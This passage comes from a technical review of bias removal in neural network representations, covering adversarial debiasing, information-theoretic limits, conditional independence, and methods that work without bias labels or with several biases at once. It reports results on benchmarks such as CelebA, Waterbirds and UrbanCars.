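- **Several kinds of attacker.** At least one should be as large as the adversary, and some should work on a version of the representation with fewer dimensions. The relevant result is the highest accuracy that any of them achieves.
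- **New data.** The test examples should come from people whose data played no part in training the encoder or the attackers.
- **A check on the attackers.** The same attackers should be able to predict the bias from the untreated representation. If they fail there too, their failure afterwards is no evidence of removal.
- **A direct test of dependence.** Repeating it with larger samples shows whether a weak dependence is still there.

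The attackers should also know how the developer altered the representation, because an edit they can reverse exactly has not removed any information. In an experiment on toxic text, Simai and colleagues tested an edit that matches the averages and covariances of toxic and non-toxic examples. Attackers recognised toxicity 71.3% of the time after the edit, but 84.9% of the time once they reversed it, close to the 86.8% for the untouched representation.

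The test must also match the goal. If the goal is to make the representation independent of the bias given the task label, the test should run attackers separately within each class, for instance on frogs alone. For linear erasure, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes protection over the whole dataset from protection within each task class.

Sample size limits what any such test can detect. With two equally common groups and n test examples, the accuracy of an attacker that guesses at random has a standard error of 0.5/√n. That is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 0.5 for 10,000, so a test on 1,000 examples cannot reliably distinguish 52% accuracy from guessing.

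A finite test cannot prove exact independence, but it can settle a more limited claim. Knobbout suggests setting the highest acceptable accuracy in advance, for example that even a very competent adversary should not be able to identify gender from a loan application more than 60% of the time. The developer can then publish the limit, the attackers used to check it, and the amount of data they had. A single attacker that exceeds the limit would refute the claim.

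## Can a bias that predicts the right answer be removed without harm?

If adversarial training succeeds, no attacker can recover the bias from the representation. When the bias also helps to predict the answer, as in Xie and colleagues' competing equilibrium, the encoder must then have discarded some information about the answer. The minimum amount of information lost depends on how closely the bias and the answer are related in the training data.

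### How much information about the answer can survive

A representation Z cannot hold more information about the task label Y than about Y and the bias variable B together:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,B) = I(Z;B) + I(Z;Y|B)

The equality splits the information into what Z reveals about B and what it adds about Y once B is known. If Z is independent of B, the first part is zero. The second part cannot exceed the uncertainty about Y that remains once B is known, so

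I(Z;Y) ≤ H(Y|B)

Suppose the answer Y and the bias B are both binary and balanced, so that identifying the answer takes 1 bit. If they agree in 90% of training examples, a representation with all information about B removed can keep at most H(Y|B) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits about the answer. This limit falls to 0.081 bits at 99% agreement and to zero at 100%.

Even this ceiling is too high. Suppose there are 100 swamp pictures, 90 of frogs and 10 of birds, and 100 sky pictures, 10 of frogs and 90 of birds. To hide the background, the encoder must produce each output equally often for swamp and sky. It can output "frog" for ten frogs from each background and "bird" for ten birds from each. The remaining 80 frogs in swamps and 80 birds against the sky must all get the same output, because any difference would reveal the background. The head can then classify 40 pictures correctly,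 but does no better than chance on the other 160.

| Bias and answer agree | Ceiling, in bits | Most an encoder can keep, in bits | Best accuracy on such data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

These limits apply to the training distribution, where the adversary gets its examples and where even the true signal is correlated with the bias. At 90% agreement, the output of an encoder that responds only to an animal's shape still carries 0.531 bits of information about the background, so the adversary penalises the encoder for encoding shape. Ignoring the background is therefore not enough to achieve full independence during training.

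### Where existing methods stop working

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove a version of the limit that allows for leakage:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;B) + H(Y|B)

Each bit of leakage a developer allows raises the ceiling by one bit. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Changizi and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer choose a limit on leakage and derives bounds for representations that stay below it.

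Li and colleagues then measured how strong a bias existing methods can handle. They began with Kim and colleagues' coloured digits, where a lower colour variance ties each digit more closely to its own colour. Earlier studies had tested variances from 0.02 to 0.05, and Li and colleagues extended this range down to zero. They define a method's breaking point as the highest variance at which it no longer does significantly better than ordinary training.

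| Method | How it works | Breaking point | Same, as a standard deviation on the 0–255 colour scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | Reduces the information shared by separate representations of task and bias | 0.002 | 11 |
| BackMI | Reduces a neural network's estimate of the leakage | 0.007 | 21 |
| Kim and colleagues | Combines a bias predictor with gradient reversal | 0.009 | 24 |
| EnD | Pushes apart the representations of examples with the same bias label | 0.012 | 28 |

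Kim and colleagues' method and EnD performed similarly in the range earlier studies had covered, so those studies could not have shown which would fail first. At zero variance, all the methods performed close to chance.

The next test used CelebA, with blond hair as the task and sex as the bias. Li and colleagues removed every bias-conflicting image, so that all the blond people were women and all the others were men. An ordinary network scored 66.1% on unbiased test images. Six methods, including Learning from Failure and Wang and colleagues' separate output heads, scored between 63.2% and 66.8%. Their estimated leakage was 0.55 to 0.57 nats, out of a maximum of 0.57, so they had removed almost none of the bias. On the Adult census data, with income as the task and every bias-conflicting example removed, all six scored between 50.1% and 50.8%, about the same as guessing.

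The bound explains only part of this failure, because it limits methods that remove the bias, and these methods kept nearly all of it. The ordinary network, which has no bias-removal step, also gets worse as exceptions become rarer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not explain this. A simpler explanation for both cases is that, without exceptions, training on the task labels does not favor the answer's true features over the bias.

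### Extra data without task labels

*SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) proposes using other data to separate the bias from the answer. It shows that when the bias determines the answer in the training data, a method can remove the bias and still predict well only if there is another distribution in which the bias does not determine the answer. The extra examples need bias labels but no task labels, so the same examples can be used for many tasks.

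Their method trains a filter that turns each image into a similar image without the bias:

1. An encoder turns the image into a code, with a penalty on the estimated information that the code contains about the bias.
2. A decoder rebuilds the original image from the code and the bias label.
3. The decoder also produces a filtered image from the same code and a neutral bias value, such as equal probabilities of male and female.
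4. A second network learns to distinguish filtered images from originals, and the filter trains against it, which helps preserve everything except the bias.

The developer then runs the biased training images through the filter and trains an ordinary classifier on the results.

On CelebA without exceptions to the bias, a filter trained only on the biased images gave 66.3% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training. Adding FFHQ, another collection of face photographs, raised this to 71.5%. Accuracy on bias-conflicting images rose from 33.9% with ordinary training to 47.2%, still slightly worse than guessing. On Adult, extra data raised accuracy from 50.1% to 74.9%, but these data were the balanced training set without its task labels, which is close to the best supplement possible.

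Much of the benefit seems to come from the extra data rather than the filter. When a classifier guessed the missing task labels so that the six other methods could also use FFHQ, they scored between 67.5% and 70.6%, compared with 72.1% for the filter. Where exceptions were available, the filter helped even without extra data, raising unbiased accuracy from 75.9% to 89.8% on the original CelebA training set. But it did not remove sex from the images, since a classifier could still identify it 84.7% of the time after filtering, compared with 98.3% before.

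### Independence given the answer

The main reply to the H(Y|B) limit is that training should aim for independence given the task label, Z ⊥ B | Y, rather than full independence. A perfect classifier meets this requirement because it outputs "frog" for every frog, so its output cannot reveal which frogs are in swamps.

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) switches between the two targets by changing the adversary's inputs. Its adversary uses the model's output probabilities instead of an internal representation.

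- **The prediction alone.** The model has to make its predictions independent of the bias, which is demographic parity.
- **The prediction and the true label.** The adversary can already guess "swamp" from the label "frog", so the model loses only if its prediction reveals something more. This trains for equality of odds, another name for equalized odds.

Zhang and colleagues also change the training step. Let g_task and g_adv be the gradients of the task loss and the adversary's loss with respect to the model's weights. The model's weights move against

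g_task − proj(g_task) − α g_adv

where proj(g_task) is the part of the task gradient that lies along g_adv. The last term works like gradient reversal. The projection term prevents the model from helping the adversary while it improves at the task. For example, suppose g_task = (2, 1), g_adv = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the projection, the total is (1, 1). Moving against it lowers the first weight, which also lowers the adversary's loss. With the projection, the total is (−1, 1), so the first weight rises and so does the adversary's loss.

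Whenever improving at the task would help the adversary, the projection prioritizes hiding the bias. If a model had only one weight, the projection would cancel the task gradient completely, and the model would lose a useful feature however small α was. This makes choosing the right target more important.

A model that reaches demographic parity may still use the bias variable. In an artificial example, an ordinary model gave group membership a weight of 0.7. Training for demographic parity changed the weight to −0.6, which cancelled the effect of group membership on the other input. Membership now counted against people, much as a colour counted against its usual digit in the linear version of ReBias.

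On Adult, with sex as the bias, Zhang and colleagues trained for equality of odds. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates became nearly equal:

| Error | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners predicted to earn over $50,000 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners predicted to earn less | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

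The remaining differences between men and women were not statistically significant. But much of the improvement in equality came from making more mistakes about the group that had previously done better. Training was also difficult, because the models tended to end up closer to demographic parity than to equality of odds until Zhang and colleagues increased α over time.

### What conditioning on the answer gains, and when it fails

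*Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) proves that conditioning on the label is the right choice for one kind of bias. The proof assumes that a signal S determines the label, and that S is correlated with the bias in training but not in use. In the linear case, the label is L = ζS and the bias is B = aS + noise. The best classifier outputs L. Its covariance with B is ζa·Var(S), which is not zero, so a loss that penalises any dependence between the output and B penalises the best classifier. Given the label, this classifier's output is constant and cannot correlate with B, so a loss that penalises only dependence given the label does not penalise it.

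They tested this on photographs of cats and dogs with dark or light fur. Each training set had fewer than 2,500 images, and the test set was balanced. The last two columns below use the same measure of dependence, HSIC, without and with conditioning on the label. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Share of dogs that are dark and of cats that are light | Ordinary training | Independence | Independence given the label |
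|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| 10% | 80.0 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| 20% | 84.5 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| 80% | 82.9 | 82.0 | 83.6 |
| 90% | 77.3 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| 100% | 61.2 | 60.6 | 61.6 |

Demanding full independence lowered accuracy in every row. Conditioning on the label avoided most of this harm, but it never beat ordinary training by more than 1.8 points, and each figure averages only three runs. Giving an adversary the label did not by itself prevent the loss of accuracy. Reimers and colleagues' version of Zhang and colleagues' label-aware adversary scored 78.5% in the 10% row and 73.1% in the 90% row, both below ordinary training.

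Conditioning gained almost nothing at 0% and 100%, where fur colour and animal always go together. The label then determines the fur colour, so H(B|Y) = 0 and every representation satisfies Z ⊥ B | Y, even one that records only fur colour. The condition weakens gradually as the two variables come closer to determining each other. With balanced binary variables, H(B|Y) equals H(Y|B). At 99% agreement both are 0.081 bits, so a network that detects only fur colour violates the condition by just that amount. When the bias is strong, full independence is therefore destructive, and conditional independence does little to remove the bias.

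Two results seem to contradict this. In the first, Reimers and colleagues trained networks to recognise crosses and squares when every cross was green and every square violet. Their three conditional methods scored 84.0% to 85.4%, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training and at most 77.1% for four earlier methods. But they tuned their own methods on an unbiased validation set and took the debiasing settings for the earlier methods from the published papers. That tuning probably supplied some of the information the training set lacked.

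In the second, Kim and colleagues gained 15 points on dogs and cats without any exceptions in training. They started from a pretrained network, which may already have learned features that distinguish the animals, so pretraining amounts to extra data. Reimers and colleagues trained from scratch to avoid this advantage, because the usual pretraining dataset contains thousands of pictures of dogs.

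### Groups with different base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, show that full independence forces a classifier to make errors when two groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people whose true answer is "yes". On a yes/no task, if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in base rates.

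If a classifier is wrong about 5% of a group, its rate of positive predictions is within 5 points of that group's base rate. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in both groups, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. In the picture example, 90% of swamp pictures and 10% of sky pictures show frogs, so the error rates must add up to at least 80 points, or 40 on average. This matches the 60% accuracy calculated earlier.

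If the classifier only approximates demographic parity, the minimum falls by the remaining gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on Adult, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned over $50,000:

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
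| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

Under the bound, exact parity requires errors of at least 19.7 points in total. The ordinary network already made more than that, so the bound alone did not force the adversary to add error here. The adversary removed most of the gap while adding less than one percentage point of overall error. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 then added 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4.

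Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) prove in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that this minimum error disappears if the representation is independent of the group given the answer. They train one adversary on the positive examples and another on the negative ones. The gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions can then be no larger than the difference in their base rates, so the method does not add to the inequality already in the labels, though it does not remove it. A developer who wants equal approval rates would still need full independence and would have to accept the minimum error that comes with it.

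### Unchanged test data, new populations and new tasks

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that removing an attribute cannot be both "effective" and "harmless" when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. Removal is effective if it takes out information about the attribute that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if the representation keeps everything that helps to predict the answer on test data. Ordinary training would encode the attribute only if it helped prediction, so removing what was encoded loses useful information.

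The second half of the argument assumes an ideal network that encodes only what it needs. Real networks often encode more. Elazar and Goldberg found that theirs learned race from tweets even though race did not help with the task, so removal can sometimes be harmless in practice. But Jones and colleagues' result helps explain why earlier comparisons on ordinary test sets found no consistent benefit from removal.

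*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) tested, among other tasks, whether a network could recognise lipstick without relying on earrings. Removing such features lowered average accuracy and affected some groups much more than others. The paper also shows that removing one misleading feature makes a model more sensitive to the others, which fits Raff and Sylvester's results on race and gender in hospital records.

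Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, consider a representation that one party designs and others reuse, which is the arrangement that Edwards and Storkey had hoped to make safe. They require a guarantee that covers every classifier anyone could build on the representation, including a malicious one. Two of their results rule this out:

- **No guarantee of demographic parity for every population.** Any classifier that sometimes says "yes" and sometimes "no" will violate demographic parity in some population. For example, one could pick only men whom it accepts and women whom it rejects. A lender's new branch may have quite different applicants from those in the designer's data.
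- **No guarantee of equalized odds for two different tasks.** This holds even with a fixed population, provided that the two tasks have different correct answers for some people and the groups' success rates differ in at least one task. No representation can then allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and guarantee equalized odds on both. A malicious user could apply the perfect classifier for one task to the other.

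As Li and colleagues point out, the first result does not rule out demographic parity on one specific task. A designer who knows the population can still train for it on that task, but should not promise that the guarantee will hold for other populations.

### What the designer must know about the tie

A designer therefore needs to know how strongly the bias is correlated with the right answer, as well as what the bias is. The correlation is easy to measure if the training examples are labelled with both the bias and the answer. The number of exceptions, where the bias points to the wrong answer, matters as well as their share, since 1% of 2,500 photographs is only 25. When there are so few, collecting more of them, or other data in which the correlation is weaker, will probably help more than changing the adversary.

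It is harder to determine whether the link between the bias and the right answer is spurious, meaning that it will disappear when the model is in use. Reimers and colleagues give examples of a spurious link and a real one. A system that warns drivers about aquaplaning may learn from pictures of dangerous conditions that all come from one test facility, because driving on flooded public roads would be unsafe. The facility's background is a spurious cue. In a system that predicts absence from work, pregnancy is a real cue, because it leads to absences in use as well as in training. An employer may have good ethical reasons to ignore pregnancy, but must expect less accurate predictions.

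The training data cannot show whether removing such a bias is harmless. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, point out that opposing causal explanations can fit the same data equally well. For example, a diagnosis might be more common in one group because the group has worse access to healthcare, or because a language model labelled reports in one language less accurately. Veitch and colleagues show that if a purely spurious association between the bias and the label arises only from how the examples were selected, the predictions should be independent of the bias given the label, even where the input causes the label.

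Wrong labels are a particular problem for conditional independence because the method treats the recorded labels as true. If doctors have missed a disease more often in women, a classifier that perfectly reproduces their records satisfies independence given the label but will keep missing the disease in women.

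## How much must be specified when the list of biases is incomplete or absent?

Every remedy so far relies on some knowledge of the bias, supplied through labels, a restricted model or an assumption about what networks learn first. Researchers disagree about whether a better algorithm could work without such knowledge or would just need it in another form.

A symmetry argument supports the second view. Suppose that every training image labelled A is a red 0 and every image labelled B is a green 1. One developer wants a model that reads digits, so colour is the bias. Another wants a model that sorts by colour, so shape is the bias. Both supply the same images and labels, in which shape and colour predict the label equally well. An algorithm that receives only these data must treat both developers alike, so its model will give at least one of them wrong answers on red 1s and green 0s.

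Networks extract colour from pixels more easily than shape. An algorithm can use this difference to decide which of the two is the bias, for example by treating whatever the network learns first as the bias. But it will make the same choice for the second developer, for whom colour is the right answer.

### The same data from two different causes

One might hope that bias-conflicting examples would settle the question. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that in general they do not. In their example, the images come in equal numbers from two sources, and the training set does not record which image came from which source:

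| Features that match the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Overall, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. Two different processes produce exactly these figures:

- Shape determines the label, apart from 25% random errors. Colour then follows the label, 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
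- Colour determines the label, apart from 15% random errors. Shape then follows the label, 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

In each case, shape and colour both match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of images. A developer would want the model to use shape in the first case and colour in the second, but the combined data are identical. More generally, the theorem shows that whenever some features are spurious, a different division into signal and bias could have generated the same inputs and labels.

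A record of which source each example came from would resolve the ambiguity. In the first case, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both sources, while the rate for colour differs between them. In the second case, colour is the stable feature. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses such a record to favour features whose relationship with the label stays the same across sources.

Lin and colleagues built both versions from coloured digits and tested them on images where the biased feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Accuracies are in per cent:

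| Method | Given the sources? | Shape is the signal | Colour is the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Training on the signal alone | Not needed | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) infers the sources from the behaviour of an ordinary model. It did as well as IRM on the first version, a standard benchmark, but far worse than chance on the second. Anyone who tested it only on the benchmark could easily conclude that it needed no information about the bias.

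The information need not be a bias label or even a record of the sources. Lin and colleagues show that an extra variable, such as the time or place of a photograph, is enough if the algorithm can use it to divide the examples into groups and two conditions hold:

- For someone who already knows the signal, the group adds no information about the label, whatever the division.
- For each biased feature, at least one division makes its relationship with the label differ between groups.

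If both conditions and some further assumptions hold, the method recovers the signal. It fails if either condition does not hold. The label cannot serve as the extra variable, because grouping by label reveals the answer and so breaks the first condition.

In practice, the choice of variable matters considerably. One task was to recognise smiling in celebrity photographs, with gender as the bias and other annotations, such as youth and eyeglasses, as the extra variables. Accuracy in the worst test condition was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as for ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% when it was given gender. Another task was to identify land cover in Africa after training on other continents. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as the extra variable, 62.5% with climate and 58.3% with ordinary training. Lin and colleagues explain that climate itself helps to predict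 land cover, which breaks the first condition. A developer can therefore leave the bias unnamed, but needs to know something about how the data arose.

### Bias labels used to choose the settings

Many methods that train without bias labels still use them to choose settings, as Liu and colleagues did for Just Train Twice. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) lists several other methods that rely on validation data with bias labels, including deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer.

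These choices can matter as much as the training method. Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*, trained an encoder on CelebA so that men's and women's representations would have the same distribution. After 49 passes over the data, a classifier on top of the encoder had 72.0% accuracy and a 3.2% violation of equalized odds. After 200 passes, accuracy was 75.8% but the violation was 31.7%. A developer who chose the most accurate version would have lost most of the fairness benefit, and would have needed bias labels to notice.

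*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* tries to do without bias labels and retraining altogether. It works on a finished network:

1. Cut up the images that the network assigns to a class, and break the network's responses to the pieces down into about ten recurring "concepts".
2. For each misclassified image in a held-out set, calculate a change in the representation that would help correct the prediction.
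3. Give a high bias score to concepts that this change adds when the network missed the class, and removes when it wrongly predicted the class.
4. Delete the high-scoring concepts from the representation whenever the network is used.

The reasoning is that a missed water bird still has its beak and feathers, so the network was probably missing the water. The paper compares the results with those of methods that use more supervision. These are accuracies on the worst group, in per cent:

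| Method | Bias labels | Retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 45.9 | 43.4 |
| *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* | None | None | 63.8 | 53.8 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | Whole network | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| DFR | Validation | Last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | Whole network | 91.4 | 88.9 |

Labels on the validation data alone were enough to match labels on all the data. But the Waterbirds column exaggerates how much the labels helped, because the results in the first two rows come from a ResNet-18, while the others come from a larger ResNet-50 and were taken from another paper. Liu and colleagues' ordinary network started from 72.6% on Waterbirds, rather than 45.9%. The CelebA column is a fairer comparison because all its results come from a ResNet-50. The methods with labels were still at least 27 points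 ahead there.

The team also used some knowledge of the bias to develop the probe. They checked the threshold for a high bias score against the known backgrounds in Waterbirds, then reused that threshold on CelebA. On coloured digits, deleting the high-scoring concepts lowered worst-group accuracy, possibly because colour and shape were too entangled to separate.

The method can find biases that a list would leave out. On CelebA, one of the concepts it found for blond hair seemed to capture the hair's length and shape, which few people labelling the data for gender would have recorded.

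### Benchmarks with one strong bias

Label-free methods also take in information from the benchmarks on which researchers develop them. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that these benchmarks contain unusual biases. It describes a bias by its magnitude and its prevalence. Magnitude is how far a feature shifts the label probabilities, measured as a divergence. Prevalence is the share of examples that have any feature whose magnitude exceeds a threshold.

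For example, suppose that 70% of the people in a photo collection are men, that 3% of the photos show a skateboard, and that 90% of the skateboarders are men. A skateboard then has a magnitude of about 0.15. The absence of a skateboard has a magnitude of only about 0.0001, because 69.4% of the remaining people are men, which is close to the overall 70%. With a threshold of 0.1, only the photos with a skateboard count, so the prevalence is 3%. In Waterbirds, by contrast, every picture has a background that strongly predicts the type of bird.

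At that threshold, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of photographs, and 0.15 for race in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores. In the standard benchmarks, the prevalence was 1. But they could measure only biases that somebody had already named, so the prevalence of biases that nobody has noticed might be different.

They then changed the bias in the training data for coloured digits. These are average accuracies on balanced test images, in per cent. The last column includes a correction that they propose:

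| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Learning from Failure, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, in every image | 53.4 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| Strong, in few images | 89.8 | 63.3 | 89.1 |
| Weak, in few images | 91.7 | 69.7 | 91.1 |
| None | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |

Learning from Failure helped only in the first row, which resembles the usual benchmarks. In the other rows, most images had no biased feature, so the network meant to be biased learned to recognise the digits themselves. Its loss on these neutral images was therefore low, so the method gave them little weight when training the main network, although they were the best source of information about digits.

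The correction scrambles each image in patches before it reaches the biased network, which destroys the digit's shape but leaves the colour. This brought average accuracy back to about the level of ordinary training. When the bias was strong but rare, it raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 85.2% with ordinary training to 90.6%. The developer no longer has to know the bias, but has to know that the signal is a shape. If the developer wanted to sort by colour instead, scrambling would destroy the bias and leave the signal intact.

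Results on less artificial datasets were mixed. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 73.1% on CelebA and from 50.9% to 59.5% on toxic comments, but lowered it from 76.4% to 73.0% on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues had reported a 4.7-point gain on MultiNLI, but their ordinary model scored only 67.9%, so part of that gain may reflect the weaker baseline. A label-free method can help on real data, but a developer without bias labels cannot directly tell whether it has helped or done harm.

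### Suppressing one bias among several

When a list names some biases and omits others, suppressing the named ones may increase reliance on the rest. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars benchmark to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a city or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of pictures, so both match in 90.25% and neither does in 0.25%.

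Researchers also found a bias that had gone unnoticed in ImageNet, one of the most studied image collections. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, but none of its validation pictures of them do. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation picture, an ordinary ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. CLIP, which learned from far more images, also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons.

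Li and colleagues conclude that existing methods tend to reduce reliance on one shortcut by increasing reliance on another. Their watermark results show that this can depend on the measure. A network trained on pictures with altered textures, which should discourage it from using texture, gained 52 points on cartons instead of 40, but its overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points instead of 26.7. The pattern is clearer on UrbanCars. In Alavi's tests, Just Train Twice closed the gap caused by unusual backgrounds but widened the gap caused by unusual objects to 16.4 points.

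Alavi explains the effect with a simple model in which each feature matches the label independently of the others. An ideal linear classifier then adds up one vote per feature, with a weight of ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is how often the feature matches the label in training. Suppose the car's shape matches 90% of the time, the background 95% and the object 80%. Their weights are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. If the shape points to the right answer, a positive total means that the classifier is right:

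| Bias removed | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 3.75 | −2.13 |
| Object | −0.74 | 5.14 | −0.74 |
| Background | 3.59 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Removing the object makes the classifier wrong about cars on unusual backgrounds, because the object had been helping to outweigh the background. The worst total still improves, from −2.13 to −0.74. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more biases never lowers accuracy on the worst group, although it can for other groups. An incomplete list can be enough if the signal outweighs all the remaining biases combined, as it does here when only the background is removed.

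Deep networks behaved similarly. On a version of Waterbirds with watermarks, randomizing the background during training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing both biases raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

The harm was much greater with eight planted biases in pictures of cats and dogs. After Alavi removed four of them, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures in which only the other four were misleading. None of those groups improved significantly. These experiments involved editing the training images rather than using an adversary, so the size of the effect may not carry over to adversarial removal. But Raff and Sylvester's adversary sometimes caused a similar shift between race and gender.

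A test limited to the listed biases would miss such a shift. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual tests mainly check whether a model avoids known shortcuts, not whether it relies on meaningful features. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for handling several shortcuts at once, but leaves open how they interact and what to do about unknown ones.

### Letting a program complete the list

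Alavi also tested whether a program could find the missing biases. The method, MD-PEEL, compares pictures that a network gets wrong with pictures it is confidently right about. A vision-language model describes both sets, a language model turns the differences into hypotheses such as "forest background", and the program edits the pictures to check whether each hypothesis affects the predictions. It then retrains the network on edited pictures. These are worst-group accuracies in per cent:

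| Method | Extra information | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| ShortcutProbe | Task labels for validation data | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | Pretrained image and language models | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 |
| MD-PEEL, library of edits | The benchmark's own edits | 93.5 | 94.1 | Not available |
| DFR | Bias labels for validation data | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 |

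With the library, MD-PEEL beat DFR without using any bias labels. But the library consisted of exactly the edits needed, such as swapping the background, so whoever built it had already specified the possible biases. Without the library, the method named plausible biases but often failed to edit them out. Only 14% to 43% of accepted background edits changed the type of background.

Bad edits can also lower accuracy. On Waterbirds with watermarks, Alavi randomized the background but let 5% of the edits replace the bird while keeping the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

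ShortcutProbe, an earlier method, is better evidence for the view that developers can avoid naming biases. It used only ordinary task labels, yet it beat DFR on UrbanCars and came within 8 points of it on the other two benchmarks. On two versions of Spawrious, a benchmark that links classes to locations, it did no better than ordinary training. MD-PEEL with generated edits improved on ordinary training there, from 55.1% to 73.2% on one version and from 34.1% to 46.5% on the other. Neither method was reliable on every benchmark, and developers have no rule for predicting which will work.

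### Several named attributes at once

Even a list that names every attribute can leave out their combinations. Suppose a representation is a single number, which is 1 for young men and older women and 0 for older men and young women. If the four groups are equally large, neither sex nor age can be predicted from this number alone, so an adversary for sex and another for age would both do no better than chance. But anyone who also knows a person's age can work out their sex from the number.

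Nicollier and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where the task was to predict whether annotators had rated a face attractive. Their method matches the distribution of representations within each group to a common target. The last three columns show violations of equalized odds, in per cent:

| Groups matched | Accuracy | By sex | By age | Across all four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 31.2 | 20.1 | 29.0 |
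| Sex only | 75.9 | 6.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| Sex and age separately | 77.7 | 26.1 | 15.7 | 22.9 |
| The four combinations | 75.2 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 12.8 |

Matching combinations of sex and age did much better across the four groups than matching each attribute separately, though accuracy fell by 2.5 points. But matching sex alone did almost as well, so missed combinations cannot be the only reason separate matching did poorly. It may also have done poorly because Nicollier and colleagues gave the two attributes equal weights and did not tune them.

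Matching every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 groups, and many will have too few examples to estimate a distribution.

In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) handle several biases without matching every combination. They train a separate encoder to recognise each named bias and add its output to the main representation while the classifier learns the task. They then discard these outputs and fine-tune the main network, penalising it if its loss is sensitive to changes in the directions associated with the biases.

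On digits with two colour biases, each matching the digit 99% of the time, this raised unbiased accuracy from 25.5% to 74.6%, compared with 69.5% for the best earlier method. On CelebA, the task was to predict gender, with lipstick and heavy make-up as the biases. Accuracy on faces that went against the bias rose from 89.1% to 94.5% for lipstick and from 84.7% to 92.0% for make-up. These results show that one network can handle two named biases, but the tests cover only those biases, so a network that had switched from relying on lipstick to relying on hair length could get the same scores.

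Dwivedi and colleagues formally define an attribute as spurious if knowing it leaves almost no uncertainty about the label, H(Y|B) ≈ 0. A digit's shape meets this definition as well as its colour does, and colour is treated as the bias only because the researchers put it on the list.

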